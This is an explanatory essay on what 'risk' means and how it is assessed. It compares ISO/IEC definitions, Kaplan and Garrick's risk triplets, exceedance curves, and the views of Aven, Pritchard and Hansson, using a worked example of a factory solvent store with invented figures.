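# What risk is, and whether a problem must be identified before its risk can be assessed

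## What do risk, hazard, event and consequence mean?

Risk, in everyday speech, is the possibility that something undesirable will happen. Many engineers, doctors, insurers, regulators and investors use narrower definitions suited to their work, so two people who discuss "the risk" of a factory or a drug may be making quite different claims. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is the event through which the hazard begins to cause harm, and a consequence is an outcome of that event. People who assess risks try to find the hazards, estimate how likely and how bad the harm would be, and judge whether the result is acceptable. It is less clear whether they can start before anyone has identified the problem, and the answer depends a good deal on what these terms mean.

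### From hazard to consequence

Suppose a factory keeps drums of flammable solvent in a storeroom beside the workshop. The solvent is the hazard, even if it stands there for twenty years and hurts nobody. The hazardous event happens when a seal fails, solvent runs across the floor, the vapour reaches a hot motor and the leak ignites. Three workers suffer burns, and their injuries are the consequence.

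The vocabulary comes largely from *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for committees that draft safety standards. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, so a burnt-out storeroom and solvent in the river both count. A "hazardous situation" is any circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. A worker who enters a solvent storeroom to fetch a drum is in a hazardous situation even though nothing has gone wrong.

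That worker is part of the store's exposure, meaning the people and things that the hazard could reach. Vulnerability is how badly the fire would affect them if it reached them. Someone in fire-resistant overalls and someone in a cotton shirt can have the same exposure but very different vulnerability.

A scenario is a described course of events from a hazard to its consequences. *The Words of Risk Analysis*, a set of teaching slides by Haugen and Rausand of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives an example that starts with gas leaking from a flange, a joint between pipes. The alarm goes off, but the shutdown system fails to stop the flow, and the gas ignites. The firefighting system puts the fire out within about an hour. Nobody is injured, but the fire damages the plant and stops production for 20 days. The same leak might have ended as an entry in a logbook if the shutdown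 system had worked, or in deaths if the firefighting system had also failed. A hazard can therefore have a range of consequences, depending on the events that follow it.

Haugen and Rausand define the hazardous event as the first event in a sequence that will lead to harm if nobody controls it, so they treat the leak as the hazardous event and the fire as a later step. In the solvent store, the event would then be the leak rather than the burning leak. Neither choice is wrong, but an analyst who counts only fires will have no record of the leaks that didn't ignite, and those near accidents are some of the best warning an operator gets. Haugen and Rausand also list more than ten other names for the hazardous event, including "critical event", "process deviation" and "accident initiator".

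### The bow-tie diagram

Engineers often draw the whole chain as a bow-tie, with the hazardous event as the knot in the middle. Lines on the left lead to the knot from everything that could cause the event, such as a corroded drum, a collision with a forklift truck or a worker lighting a cigarette. Lines on the right lead from the knot to the possible consequences, such as burns, a ruined building, a polluted river or a lost week of production. Barriers are drawn across the lines. Those on the left are proactive and are meant to prevent the event, such as sound drums, a tray that catches spills, ventilation and a ban on naked flames. Those on the right are reactive and limit the consequences, such as an alarm, sprinklers, fire doors and a second exit. The side a barrier falls on depends on which event the analyst puts in the middle, so a vapour detector is proactive if that event is a fire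 but reactive if it is a leak.

Barriers against an accident can fail together, even if they are listed separately on paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 probability of failure. If the failures were independent, the probability that all three valves fail would be one in a billion. But a single fire or maintenance mistake may disable all three, which makes that calculation invalid. In the solvent store, the alarm and the sprinkler pump can fail together in the same way if they share an electrical circuit.

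The manager can also do without the diagram by replacing the solvent with a liquid that does not burn. Safety engineers call this inherent safety. ISO and the IEC rank it ahead of guards and protective devices, with information for users last, since guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a further reason for preferring it: as long as flammable material is present, an unforeseen chain of events can still start a fire. To decide on the swap, the manager needs to know that the solvent burns, but she does not need a list of every possible spark. She should also find out what the replacement does to people who breathe it, because a measure against one risk can create another.

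### Five things that people call a risk

None of this has yet pinned down the word "risk" itself. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson separates five technical meanings that are in common use. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, illustrates them all with smoking, but they fit the storeroom just as well:

1. An unwanted event that may or may not occur. "Fire is the main risk in the storeroom."
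2. The cause of such an event. "That solvent is a risk."
3. The probability of the event. "The risk of a fire this year is one in a thousand."
4. The expected value of the event, which weights how bad it would be by how probable it is. "The risk from the store is 0.003 injuries a year."
5. The fact that somebody decides with known probabilities. "We have such good fire records for stores like this that buying insurance is a decision under risk."

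Engineers mostly use "risk" to mean a probability or an expected value, according to Hansson, and expected value is the standard meaning in professional risk analysis. Mathematicians have calculated expected values since the 17th century, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces the practice of calling them "risk" to the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of nuclear accidents from 1975. Some analysts now regard this as the only correct usage. The entry also cites linguistic research which found that the technical definitions have had virtually no influence on how people use the word outside technical work.

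People can seem to disagree about a risk when they are only using the word differently. Suppose a company has two solvent stores (the figures are invented). The north store has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire each year, and one person works in it. The south store has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and thirty people work in it. A fire in either store would injure everyone who works there. The factory manager says the north store is the greater risk, meaning that a fire is more likely there. The company doctor says the south store is, meaning that its expected injuries are higher, at 0.003 a year against 0.001. Both are right, and they accept the same figures. If they made their points without the word "risk", the contradiction would disappear. They may still disagree about which store to make safe first, but agreeing on a definition of "risk" won't settle that.

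Even a carefully drafted definition can use "risk" in more than one sense. OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, published a risk lexicon in 2021 because so many definitions were in circulation, and it had two expert panels review the wording, one of its own staff and one of outside academics. The lexicon defines risk as a function of the level of a hazard and the likelihood that the hazard will cause harm, but the note underneath calls risk "an event that can have negative impact", which is a different meaning. The French word *risque* can also mean the potential source of harm, which English speakers would call the hazard, according to Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary.

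Hansson's fifth meaning differs from the others because it describes what somebody knows. Decision theorists call a decision one "under risk" when the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are not, or not precisely enough. Taken strictly, only decisions about dice, coins and other textbook devices are made under risk. Hansson concludes that almost every real decision is made under uncertainty, which people sometimes simplify by treating an estimated probability as if it were known. This is usually sensible for the failure rate of a component with a long, well-documented history, but much less so for a new type of component, where the figure is an expert's guess.

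In ordinary usage, a person can be uncertain about a danger without being at risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a walker who does not know whether grass snakes are poisonous. She runs no risk of being poisoned by one, because they are not poisonous. Similarly, a night guard who wrongly believes that the drums in a storeroom hold solvent is safe, even though he is worried. If the drums do hold solvent, he is in danger even if he believes that they hold water. Risk in this sense exists whether or not anybody notices it, but somebody must notice it before it can be assessed.

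### The two definitions behind most standards

ISO and the IEC define risk in Guide 51 as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the store, these are how often people are inside, how often leaks ignite, and whether anyone can get out in time. ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Its notes define an effect as a deviation from the expected, which can be positive, negative or both.

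The two overlap on the obvious cases and part company at the edges. The table applies each wording literally to the factory.

| What may happen | A risk under Guide 51? | A risk under ISO 31000? |
|---|---|---|
| The leak ignites and burns workers | Yes | Yes, if it affects any of the firm's objectives, which it almost certainly would |
| The price of solvent falls by a third | No, it harms nobody | Yes, a positive one |
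| A large customer cancels an order | No, there is no injury or damage | Yes |
| Solvent reaches a river that figures in none of the firm's objectives | Yes, as damage to the environment | No, unless fines or bad publicity follow |
| Vapour gives the staff rashes every year, as everyone expects | Yes, with a probability close to 1 | Doubtful, since nothing deviates from the expected |

So ISO 31000 takes in opportunities and purely commercial losses that Guide 51 leaves out. Guide 51 takes in harm to people and places whether or not they figure in anyone's plans, and it has no trouble with harm that everybody sees coming. The river is the case that matters most for safety. ISO wrote its standard for risk "faced by organizations", and the organisation sets the objectives. A conscientious firm will include clean rivers and healthy neighbours among them, and then the gap closes, but it is the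 firm's list that closes it and not the definition. (Even the word "harm" hides a judgement about what is worth protecting.)

The split looks deliberate, since ISO/IEC's *Risk management* (2002), an earlier vocabulary for the whole field, directed readers to Guide 51 for safety matters. ISO has also acknowledged the ordinary usage. A note in the common definitions for its management standards, reproduced by the European Union's railway agency, ERA, concedes that people sometimes say "risk" when only negative consequences are possible. Guide 51 is more settled than ISO 31000. ISO/IEC confirmed Guide 51 in July 2025, whereas by June 2026 ISO had a third edition of 31000 in committee draft, so the wording of 31000 may change. For a question about dangers, the ordinary sense is the useful one. Like Guide 51, it requires an undesirable consequence, but it can also cover losses other than injury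 and damage.

### Assessing a risk and managing it

Risk assessment produces a judgement and is one part of risk management, which covers everything an organisation does about risk. Guide 51 divides assessment into risk analysis, which identifies the hazards and estimates the risk from each, and risk evaluation, which determines whether that risk is tolerable. ISO 31000 divides the same work into three steps, called risk identification, risk analysis and risk evaluation. The organisation defines its scope, context and criteria before these steps and treats the risk after them. The management process also includes monitoring, review and reporting. OPSS uses "risk analysis" more broadly, to cover assessment, evaluation, management and communication together, so the term's meaning depends on the document.

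ISO and the IEC set out a procedure in which assessment ends with judging whether the risk is tolerable. For the storeroom, the assessor first works out who uses the room and who else a fire could affect. She establishes what the room is for and how people can be expected to misuse it, for example by propping the fire door open or smoking inside when it rains. She identifies each hazard, and the situations and events that could turn it into harm, from the delivery of the drums to their disposal. She then estimates the risk to each group of people and judges whether it is tolerable. If it is not, the company reduces the risk, which is management, and she repeats the assessment to see what risk remains and whether the measures have created new hazards.

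Estimation comes after identification and is done hazard by hazard, so a hazard that nobody has listed gets no estimate. ISO and the IEC write that the public takes "safe" to mean protection from all hazards, when it means protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". Hansson similarly says that any risk must involve something unknown, or there would be no risk, and something known, or the uncertainty would not amount to a risk for us.

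He does not say how much. In the storeroom, the assessor knows what is in the drums, how it catches fire and what fire does to people. In real cases, people often know less. The drums may have no labels. People may know what the drums contain but not how it could escape, or workers may be falling ill while nobody can say what in the building is causing it. Which parts of the chain must somebody know before there is anything to assess?

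## How is risk calculated, and what do the rival definitions add?

Looking at what goes into a risk calculation is one way to find out what somebody must know first. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a list, and many engineers still use this definition.

### The set of triplets

For Kaplan and Garrick, a risk analysis answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The analyst writes the answers as a table with one line for each scenario. Line i holds a description of the scenario, sᵢ, its probability, pᵢ, and a measure of the damage, xᵢ. These entries form a "triplet", and the risk is the whole set:

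R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Each line stands for a category of scenarios. "Pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each causing slightly different damage. The analyst has to define the categories so that no event falls into two of them. In the solvent store, a small fire that reaches the drums and ends in an explosion counts only as an "explosion".

Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for how often something happens over repeated trials, and "probability" for how confident somebody is. They need probability because there are no explosion statistics for a store that has never exploded. They imagine a blindfolded person about to draw a coupon from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. "Probability 0.632" means her degree of confidence that the coupon will be number 632 or lower, and she can be equally confident about a horse race or a fire.

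Risk then depends on the observer. Kaplan and Garrick recall a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching in carried no risk, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. In ordinary usage he was at risk whatever he believed, but Kaplan and Garrick answer that any attempt to specify an "absolute" risk ends up describing someone else's perceived risk. They still hold that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same result, so they don't treat every figure as equally good. They also count awareness as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole round the corner runs less risk than one who doesn't.

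*Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) still cites the definition for the rule that a quantitative analysis must compute both the probabilities and the consequences of failure scenarios.

### Two scenarios with the same expected loss

In this example, which uses invented figures to keep the arithmetic easy, a large solvent store stands beside a workshop where 200 people work. A small fire would kill one worker in the storeroom, and an explosion would kill all 200 people in the workshop.

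| Scenario | Probability in a year | Deaths | Expected deaths a year | Probability of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fire | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0201 |
| Explosion | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

The assessor gets the last column by sorting the scenarios from least to most damage and adding up the probabilities from the bottom. Only the explosion kills 200 people, so the probability of at least 200 deaths is 0.0001. Both scenarios kill at least one person, so the probability of at least one death is 0.0001 + 0.02, or 0.0201.

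These figures, plotted against the number of deaths, make an exceedance curve, which Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve. Here the curve has two steps. It is 0.0201 for one death, drops to 0.0001 for two, stays there through 200 and then falls to zero. The long flat stretch is there because the list has only two scenarios. A longer list would include fires that kill three people or thirty, and with enough scenarios the steps would approach a smooth curve. When the damage is measured in deaths, engineers call the curve an FN curve and usually draw it on logarithmic scales. According to TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, the FN curve came out of the nuclear industry in the 1960s, and many industries now use it to limit risks as well as display them.

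Each scenario has an expected loss of 0.02 deaths a year, for a total of 0.04. That total doesn't show that a fatal fire is expected about once every 50 years and an explosion about once every 10,000. Over 40 years of operation, the chance of at least one fatal fire is about 55%, and the chance of an explosion is about 0.4%. The manager's own records will therefore give her a rough check on the probability of a fatal fire but almost none on the probability of an explosion, even though half of the expected loss depends on it.

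She can calculate the expected loss from the curve by adding its heights at one death, two deaths and so on up to 200, which gives 0.0201 + 199 × 0.0001 = 0.04. She can't work out the curve from the expected loss alone, because many different curves add up to 0.04.

The difference matters when she has money for only one safety measure. Suppose one measure would end the fatal fires, another would prevent the explosion, and they cost the same. Either would cut the expected loss by 0.02, so that figure gives her no reason to prefer one. If she ends the fires, the remaining curve is a flat line at 0.0001 out to 200 deaths. If she prevents the explosion, there is still a 0.02 chance of one death, but no chance of more. The two curves cross, so neither risk is simply the bigger one. Kaplan and Garrick think that a manager in this position may do better to look at both curves and ask what the difference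 is worth to her than to reduce each to a number. In their view, no risk is acceptable in isolation, because people accept an option together with its costs, benefits and risk.

The curve also leaves out the scenarios. Fifty corroding drums and one faulty heater could produce the same curve, so she would have to go back to the table to find out what to repair.

### Why expected loss makes a poor definition

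The Reactor Safety Study started the habit of calling an expected value "the risk", but it offered more than a single number. It contained what Kaplan and Garrick describe as probably the best-known risk curves, including ones for air crashes and dam failures. Kaplan and Garrick object to "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent small accident. They prefer to say that risk is probability *and* consequence.

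Sven Ove Hansson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a moral objection to ranking options by expected deaths. A 1 in 1,000 chance that one person will die comes to 0.001 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people will die comes to 0.0005, so anyone who ranks options this way must prefer the second. Many people would accept more expected deaths to rule out the chance of fifty dying, and Hansson regards that caution as morally reasonable. He makes a similar point about fairness. Exposing one person to a 90% chance of being killed comes to 0.9 expected deaths, and exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each comes to 1, so anyone using the same ranking would single out the one person.

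Someone who favors expected values can handle the first case by counting fifty deaths as more than fifty times as bad as one. This is a legitimate way to make a decision, but the result then depends on attitudes to disasters as well as on the store. Two managers who feel differently about disasters would report different "risks" for the same building, and a reader could not tell whether they disagreed about the solvent or about how bad disasters are. The extra weighting doesn't solve the fairness case, where the problem is who bears the chance of dying. An exceedance curve doesn't solve it either, because it shows the number of deaths but not how the danger was spread beforehand. To show that, the assessor has to calculate each person's risk separately.

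Expected loss is still a good summary for someone who faces a risk many times over. An insurer with 10,000 such stores, all independent of one another, should expect about 200 fatal fires and one explosion a year, with 400 deaths in total. There will be no explosion in some years and two in others, but over a decade 0.04 deaths per store per year is a decent forecast. The manager of one store will never see anything like that average. Expected loss is therefore worth keeping as a measure of risk, but not as its definition.

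### How sure is anyone of the curve?

Kaplan and Garrick remark that whenever an analyst presents a risk curve, somebody asks how confident she is in it, even though the probabilities were already supposed to express her confidence. To make sense of the question, they imagine running the store for an enormous number of years and counting how often each scenario occurs, which would give its true frequency. Nobody can do this experiment, so the analyst spreads her probability over the frequencies it might have produced. This gives her a family of curves instead of one. For instance, she might be 90% confident that the frequency of 200 or more deaths is no higher than the value on a particular curve.

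The figure of 0.0001 for the explosion could have come from an assessor who does not know whether vapour in this building can ever become concentrated enough to explode. She thinks there is a 90% chance that it can't, in which case the frequency is zero, and a 10% chance that it can, in which case she would expect an explosion about once in 1,000 years. The average is 0.0001 a year, but she believes the true frequency is either zero or about 0.001, and she might be able to find out which from a week of measurements. The family of curves records this uncertainty, which the single curve leaves out.

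All of these calculations start from the list of triplets, and the assessor can't write a triplet until she has described at least one course of events and chosen a measure of damage. Kaplan and Garrick mention in a footnote that taking the probabilities out of the triplets leaves a definition of "hazard", so a hazard in that sense already needs a scenario and a consequence. To calculate expected loss, the assessor must also express all the damage in one unit so that she can add it up. If she cares about burns, deaths and a polluted river, she first has to decide how much each counts relative to the others. With the triplets she can keep them separate, and the curve becomes a surface with an axis for each kind of damage.

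Kaplan and Garrick add one more line to the list, labelled "other", for whatever it has missed. TU Delft's course text *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* still teaches this. An analyst can assign that line a probability, but she can't describe a course of events for it or specify the damage.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

People who deal with floods and other natural hazards often split the calculation into three factors and write "risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability". TU Delft gives the formula a precise meaning, as a chain of conditional probabilities:

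P(harm) = P(hazard) × P(exposure, given the hazard) × P(harm, given both)

In its flood example, the hazard is a high water level. The exposure is a breach in the dike caused by that water, because the breach puts people in the water's path. The vulnerability is the number of deaths once both have happened, which depends on warnings and evacuation. "Hazard" has a slightly different meaning here. A drum of solvent is a hazard in the usual sense, but it has no probability, so the first factor has to be the probability of an event, such as a leak that ignites.

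The 0.02 for the small fire might come from three figures. A leak ignites about once in ten years (0.1), somebody is in the room in four out of ten of those fires (0.4), and that person dies in half of those cases (0.5). Multiplying the three gives 0.02.

Overlooking the word "given" can make the answer badly wrong. Suppose people are in the storeroom for 5% of the year. An assessor who used that figure as the exposure would get 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025, which is one-eighth of the correct value. People are in the room during 40% of the fires because they start many of them, by pouring solvent near a hot motor or by lighting a cigarette. Multiplying the factors does not imply that they are independent. The formula also does not justify rating each factor from 1 to 5 and multiplying the ratings, because most such scales are not built so that a hazard rated 4 is twice a hazard rated 2.

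What the sign does mean is that harm needs all three. If any factor falls to zero, so does the product, and the manager therefore has three places to look for a remedy:

- **Hazard.** She can store less solvent, switch to one that doesn't burn, or improve the ventilation.
- **Exposure.** She can pump the solvent to the workshop through a pipe, so that nobody has to go in for it.
- **Vulnerability.** She can issue fire-resistant overalls, fit a second exit and train people to use it.

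Halving one of the three factors halves the calculated risk only if the other two stay the same, and often they don't. Locking a store's back door to stop people wandering in lowers exposure, but it can trap anyone inside during a fire. Moving the store to the far end of the site puts fewer people near a fire, but it also leaves fewer people close enough to smell a leak.

Each scenario also needs its own split. The pipe would protect the worker who fetches solvent but do almost nothing for the 200 people next door, whom an explosion could kill even though they never enter the storeroom. And if the last factor is an average number of deaths, the product is expected loss again, with the same faults.

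Before anyone can put numbers in the formula, somebody must describe the event, the people within its reach and the harm. Using the three words as rough headings requires less detail. TU Delft notes that people use them to organise discussion of complex subjects where calculation may not be possible, as in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A manager with a room full of unlabelled drums can already list who works nearby and which of them would struggle to get out quickly. Her list will be provisional, because how far the harm reaches depends on what is in the drums.

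### Aven: uncertainty comes before probability

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, thinks that definitions built on probability confuse risk with a way of measuring it. He led the group that wrote *Risk Analysis Foundations* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2015), a discussion paper for the Society for Risk Analysis. The paper is not the society's official position, and not everyone in the group agrees with all of it. In Aven's view, risk consists of the events an activity may lead to, their consequences for something people value, and the uncertainty about both. By this definition, the factory faces a risk as soon as it stores solvent and the outcome is uncertain, even if nobody estimates a probability.

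Analysts use probabilities to describe how large a risk is. Aven and colleagues list the triplets and expected loss among the possible descriptions, and say none of them is the risk itself. They add their own triplet, (C′, Q, K). C′ is the set of consequences the analyst chooses to specify. Q is a measure of the uncertainty about them, usually a probability. K is the background knowledge behind C′ and Q, and a judgement of its strength. Knowledge counts as stronger when the assumptions are well justified, relevant and reliable data are plentiful, experts agree, and people understand the phenomenon being assessed.

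Suppose two assessors each estimate the probability of an explosion at a store as 0.0001 a year. The first has records of ten explosions in 100,000 years of combined operation at thousands of similar stores. The second is dealing with a new solvent, has one expert's opinion, and has assumed that the ventilation never stops. A manager who saw only the numbers would treat the stores alike. On Aven's approach, the assessors would also report the strength of their knowledge, which is strong for the first and weak for the second.

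Kaplan and Garrick's much older paper provides the basis for a good objection. They use probability to express uncertainty, and when data run short "there is nothing else one can do but use probability." The second assessor should therefore spread her probability over a wide range of frequencies, rather than report 0.0001 with a caveat, and the first assessor should spread hers over a narrow range. The two families of curves will look quite different, and it is hard to see what the word "weak" adds to them. If uncertainty did go beyond probability, we would want to know how far, and any numerical answer looks like another probability.

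Aven and colleagues reply that every probability is conditional on background knowledge. If the expert assumed that the ventilation never stops, every curve in the family depends on that assumption, however widely the curves spread. She can assign a probability to a breakdown, but she will then rely on other assumptions, perhaps about maintenance or the power supply. She has to stop at some point, and she records her remaining assumptions in K.

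This seems right, and it is a strong case for reporting assumptions next to the numbers, but a weaker one for redefining risk, because Kaplan and Garrick could attach the same note to their curves without changing their definition. A manager given a verdict of "weak" also knows only that she shouldn't rely on 0.0001, not whether to plan for 0.001 or 0.01. The detail behind the verdict is more useful to her, because if the verdict depends on the ventilation, she can send someone to check the fans.

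In *On the gap between theory and practice in defining and understanding risk*, Aven (2023) acknowledges that applied work still uses all kinds of definitions, many of them decades old, but he rejects the explanation that risk science has lost contact with its applications. In *Conceptualizing and characterizing risk*, Aven (2026) addresses economists, who commonly describe risk by expected values, by variance (how widely outcomes spread around their average) or by value-at-risk (a loss that an investor should exceed only with some small stated probability). He argues that a broader view would also include the state of knowledge and possible surprises.

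Aven's concept requires less description in advance than any of the calculations. An assessor can say that a room of unlabelled drums carries a risk as long as there is an activity and something people value is at stake. To say how much risk, she must specify the consequences and judge how uncertain they are, which takes nearly everything the triplets require. Unlike the triplets, Aven's concept also expects her to record how much of this is guesswork.

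### Pritchard: how easily it could have happened

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard objects to measuring risk by probability. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, retell his main example, in which an evil scientist has hidden a large bomb in a populated area. In one version, it will go off only if six particular numbers come up in the next national lottery draw, at odds of fourteen million to one. In the other, it will go off only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds are the same. He thinks the lottery bomb is clearly far riskier, because it would go off if a few coloured balls fell a certain way, whereas the world would have to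 go very differently for the other bomb to go off.

His modal account turns this into a definition. Philosophers call a complete way things could have been a "possible world", and they treat a world as close to ours if little would have to change to get there. The risk of an event depends on the closest world in which it happens, and the closer that world is, the higher the risk.

The modal account can distinguish two solvent stores with the same yearly probability of fire by how much would have to go differently for a fire to start. In one, vapour collects every afternoon, and a single cigarette would ignite it. In the other, a drum would have to split while the ventilation was down and the sparkproof motor was faulty. Pritchard would call the first store riskier. Safety engineers reason similarly when they count the barriers between a plant and an accident, or worry about near misses. They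 can often do this before they have any meaningful probabilities, which is probably the most useful thing about the modal idea.

The bomb example is weaker. When Ebert and colleagues put Pritchard's two cases to 105 people, respondents tended to prefer the version with the horse and the Queen, as he would predict, but most judged the two risks equal. They may also have doubted the odds. A bookmaker quoted Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to 1 on a football result much like the one in the story, and if all three events were independent and that unlikely, the chance of an explosion would be 1 in 125 billion. Anyone who sensed that an explosion was so unlikely had a good probabilistic reason to prefer that version.

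Ebert and colleagues' main objection to modal risk concerns decisions. Someone about to drill into a wall of a West Australian house built in the 1970s wants to know the risk that the wall contains asbestos. No world is closer to the actual world than the actual world, so if the wall contains asbestos, the modal risk is as high as it can be. The risk is low only if the wall contains none. He therefore cannot judge the risk to be low without assuming that there is no asbestos, which is what he doesn't know.

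Pritchard replies by distinguishing the actual risk from a reasonable assessment of it. A person with limited evidence can reasonably judge that the risk is low, even if the wall turns out to contain asbestos and the judgement is false. People do make reasonable mistakes, but the distinction doesn't help the man with the drill. To judge reasonably that the modal risk is low, he needs good enough evidence to judge that the wall is clean, and with that evidence he would have little need to ask about the risk. He wants to say that the wall may contain asbestos but probably doesn't, which he can do by giving a probability.

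Ebert and colleagues suggest replacing closeness with normality, so that an event is riskier the less abnormal it would be. This avoids the problem with the wall, because abnormal things do happen. On both their account and Pritchard's, the risk that either of two things will happen is no higher than the greater of the two separate risks, which Ebert and colleagues count in their account's favour. People do reason like this. Someone worried about being late for a meeting may decide that a breakdown is unlikely and a traffic jam is unlikely, so there is nothing to worry about. But this reasoning would mislead a storekeeper with fifty drums. If each drum has a 0.0004 chance of starting a fire in a year, the chance that at least one will is about 0.02, yet on both accounts the fifty together are no riskier than the worst one. She could keep adding identical drums without ever raising the risk,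 which is hard to accept of anything an engineer would call risk.

To apply the modal account, an assessor must describe the event, decide which facts to hold fixed, and have some way of telling how far away a possible world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says it is far from clear how to define that distance. The assessor does not have to say how bad the event would be, because closeness does not depend on severity. If one dropped spanner would be enough to cause either a bruised toe or an explosion, the two are equally close, and the assessor needs something other than closeness to distinguish them.

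## What makes a consequence undesirable, and who decides?

Almost everyone agrees that an explosion is worse than a bruised toe, but people disagree about how bad many other consequences are, and sometimes about whether they are bad at all. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Hansson, 2005) gives the example of a tourist who hopes for a sunny week and talks about the "risk" of rain, while a farmer whose crops need water talks about the "chance" of it. Hansson concludes that risk is a value-laden concept, and a negative one, because a risk is something unwanted.

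The tourist and the farmer can both accept a forecast that gives a 60% probability of rain on Thursday. A better forecast wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they want different things from the week. Values determine whether rain belongs on a list of risks, but the example doesn't show that the 60% depends on values too, since the forecaster can arrive at it without knowing what anybody wants.

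Values also affect which dangers people try to address. In *Collective Decisions Involving Risk*, Dobell and Parson (1986) mention a people in Zaire who lived with fever, leprosy, malaria and parasites but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning as the risks to worry about. Leaving malaria off this list did not reduce their chance of falling ill with it.

### Do probabilities depend on values as well?

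Some philosophers think that values also enter the estimates in another way. A scientist who accepts or rejects a hypothesis may be wrong either way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk". Scientists usually take more care to avoid false positives, which report an effect that isn't there, than false negatives, which miss a real one. An engineer who suspects a defect in an aircraft engine has the opposite priority, because it is better to delay a flight unnecessarily than to take off with a faulty engine. How much evidence she should demand depends on a value judgement about how bad each mistake would be.

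But this is a judgement about what to do. Suppose a delay costs $50,000 and a crash would cost $500 million, including the value the airline places on the passengers' lives. On expected cost, the airline should delay the flight if the probability of a crash is above 50,000 ÷ 500,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. Anyone who values the passengers' lives more highly will use a lower threshold. Neither threshold is evidence of whether the actual probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The engineer can report her probability and leave the threshold to somebody else.

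An assessor can't keep values out of her work entirely, because she has to choose a method and interpret ambiguous data before she can report a probability. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1989), in *Risk: A Guide to Controversy*, describes such a choice in chemical testing. Testing many chemicals on small samples misses more of the dangerous ones than testing fewer chemicals on large samples, though it also raises fewer false alarms. If a regulator then treats "no effect found" as "safe", the people exposed to the dangerous chemicals that were missed bear the harm.

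A careful analyst can correct for much of this. A small study that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, so it should lower her estimate of the probability of harm only a little. The scientists' priorities affected what they found out, but they don't justify a stronger conclusion than the data support. In *The realities of risk-cost-benefit analysis* (2015), Fischhoff distinguishes ethical judgements, which people make when they set the terms of an analysis, from scientific judgements, which they make when they carry it out. He counts both as subjective, but a toxicologist's hunch about a dose still differs from a preference about whom to protect.

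Paul Slovic, another psychologist, goes further in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, arguing that danger is real but risk is socially constructed, and that risk assessment is inherently subjective. This is a plausible account of how people produce assessments, but it doesn't follow that a preference is ever a good reason to change a probability. A farmer who raises the chance of rain from 60% to 80% because he badly needs it has made a mistake.

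Regulators can also act on evidence that would not satisfy a scientist, because a regulator's mistake has different consequences from a textbook editor's. If early tests suggest that a new substance is harmful but don't prove it, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says the claim can consistently be left out of textbooks while the substance is restricted.

### One set of facts, three rankings

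Values have a much more obvious effect when an assessor combines different kinds of harm. In the invented example below, the factory manager compares three solvents. One burns easily, one gives off toxic vapour, and one stays in the river for years. For each kind of harm, the assessor estimates each solvent's expected damage over ten years and scales it so that the worst solvent on the market would score 100.

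| Solvent | Fire injuries | Illness from vapour | Damage to the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flammable | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Toxic | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Persistent | 10 | 10 | 100 |

To get one figure for each solvent, she multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. An assessor who gives fire 70% of the weight, illness 20% and the river 10% gets 75 for the flammable solvent, 23 for the toxic one and 19 for the persistent one. The same estimates give totals of 34, 66 and 28 if the weights are 20%, 60% and 20%, so the toxic solvent is the riskiest. They give 30, 38 and 64 if the river gets 60% and fire and illness get 20% each, so the persistent solvent is the riskiest.

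Fischhoff and two colleagues made the same point in 1984 about six competing energy technologies. The ranking depended on the definition of risk, and they called choosing a definition a political act. Some rankings are still better than others. A fourth solvent that scored 100 in every column would be the riskiest whatever the weights, so it makes sense to look for options like that before arguing about how much a river matters.

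An assessor who counts only deaths still has to choose a unit. Fischhoff takes an example from Crouch and Wilson, who found that over thirty years American coal mines became much safer in accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous in deaths per employee. Both can be true because each miner was digging more coal. In a made-up example, a mine that produces a million tons a year once needed 1,000 workers and lost two of them a year. It now needs 400 and loses 0.9 a year on average. Deaths per million tons have fallen from 2 to 0.9, while deaths per thousand workers have risen from 2 to 2.25. Crouch and Wilson suggest that the first measure suits someone who has to secure the nation's coal supply, and the second suits a labour leader. Another common unit, lost years of life expectancy, gives a young miner's death more weight than an old miner's.

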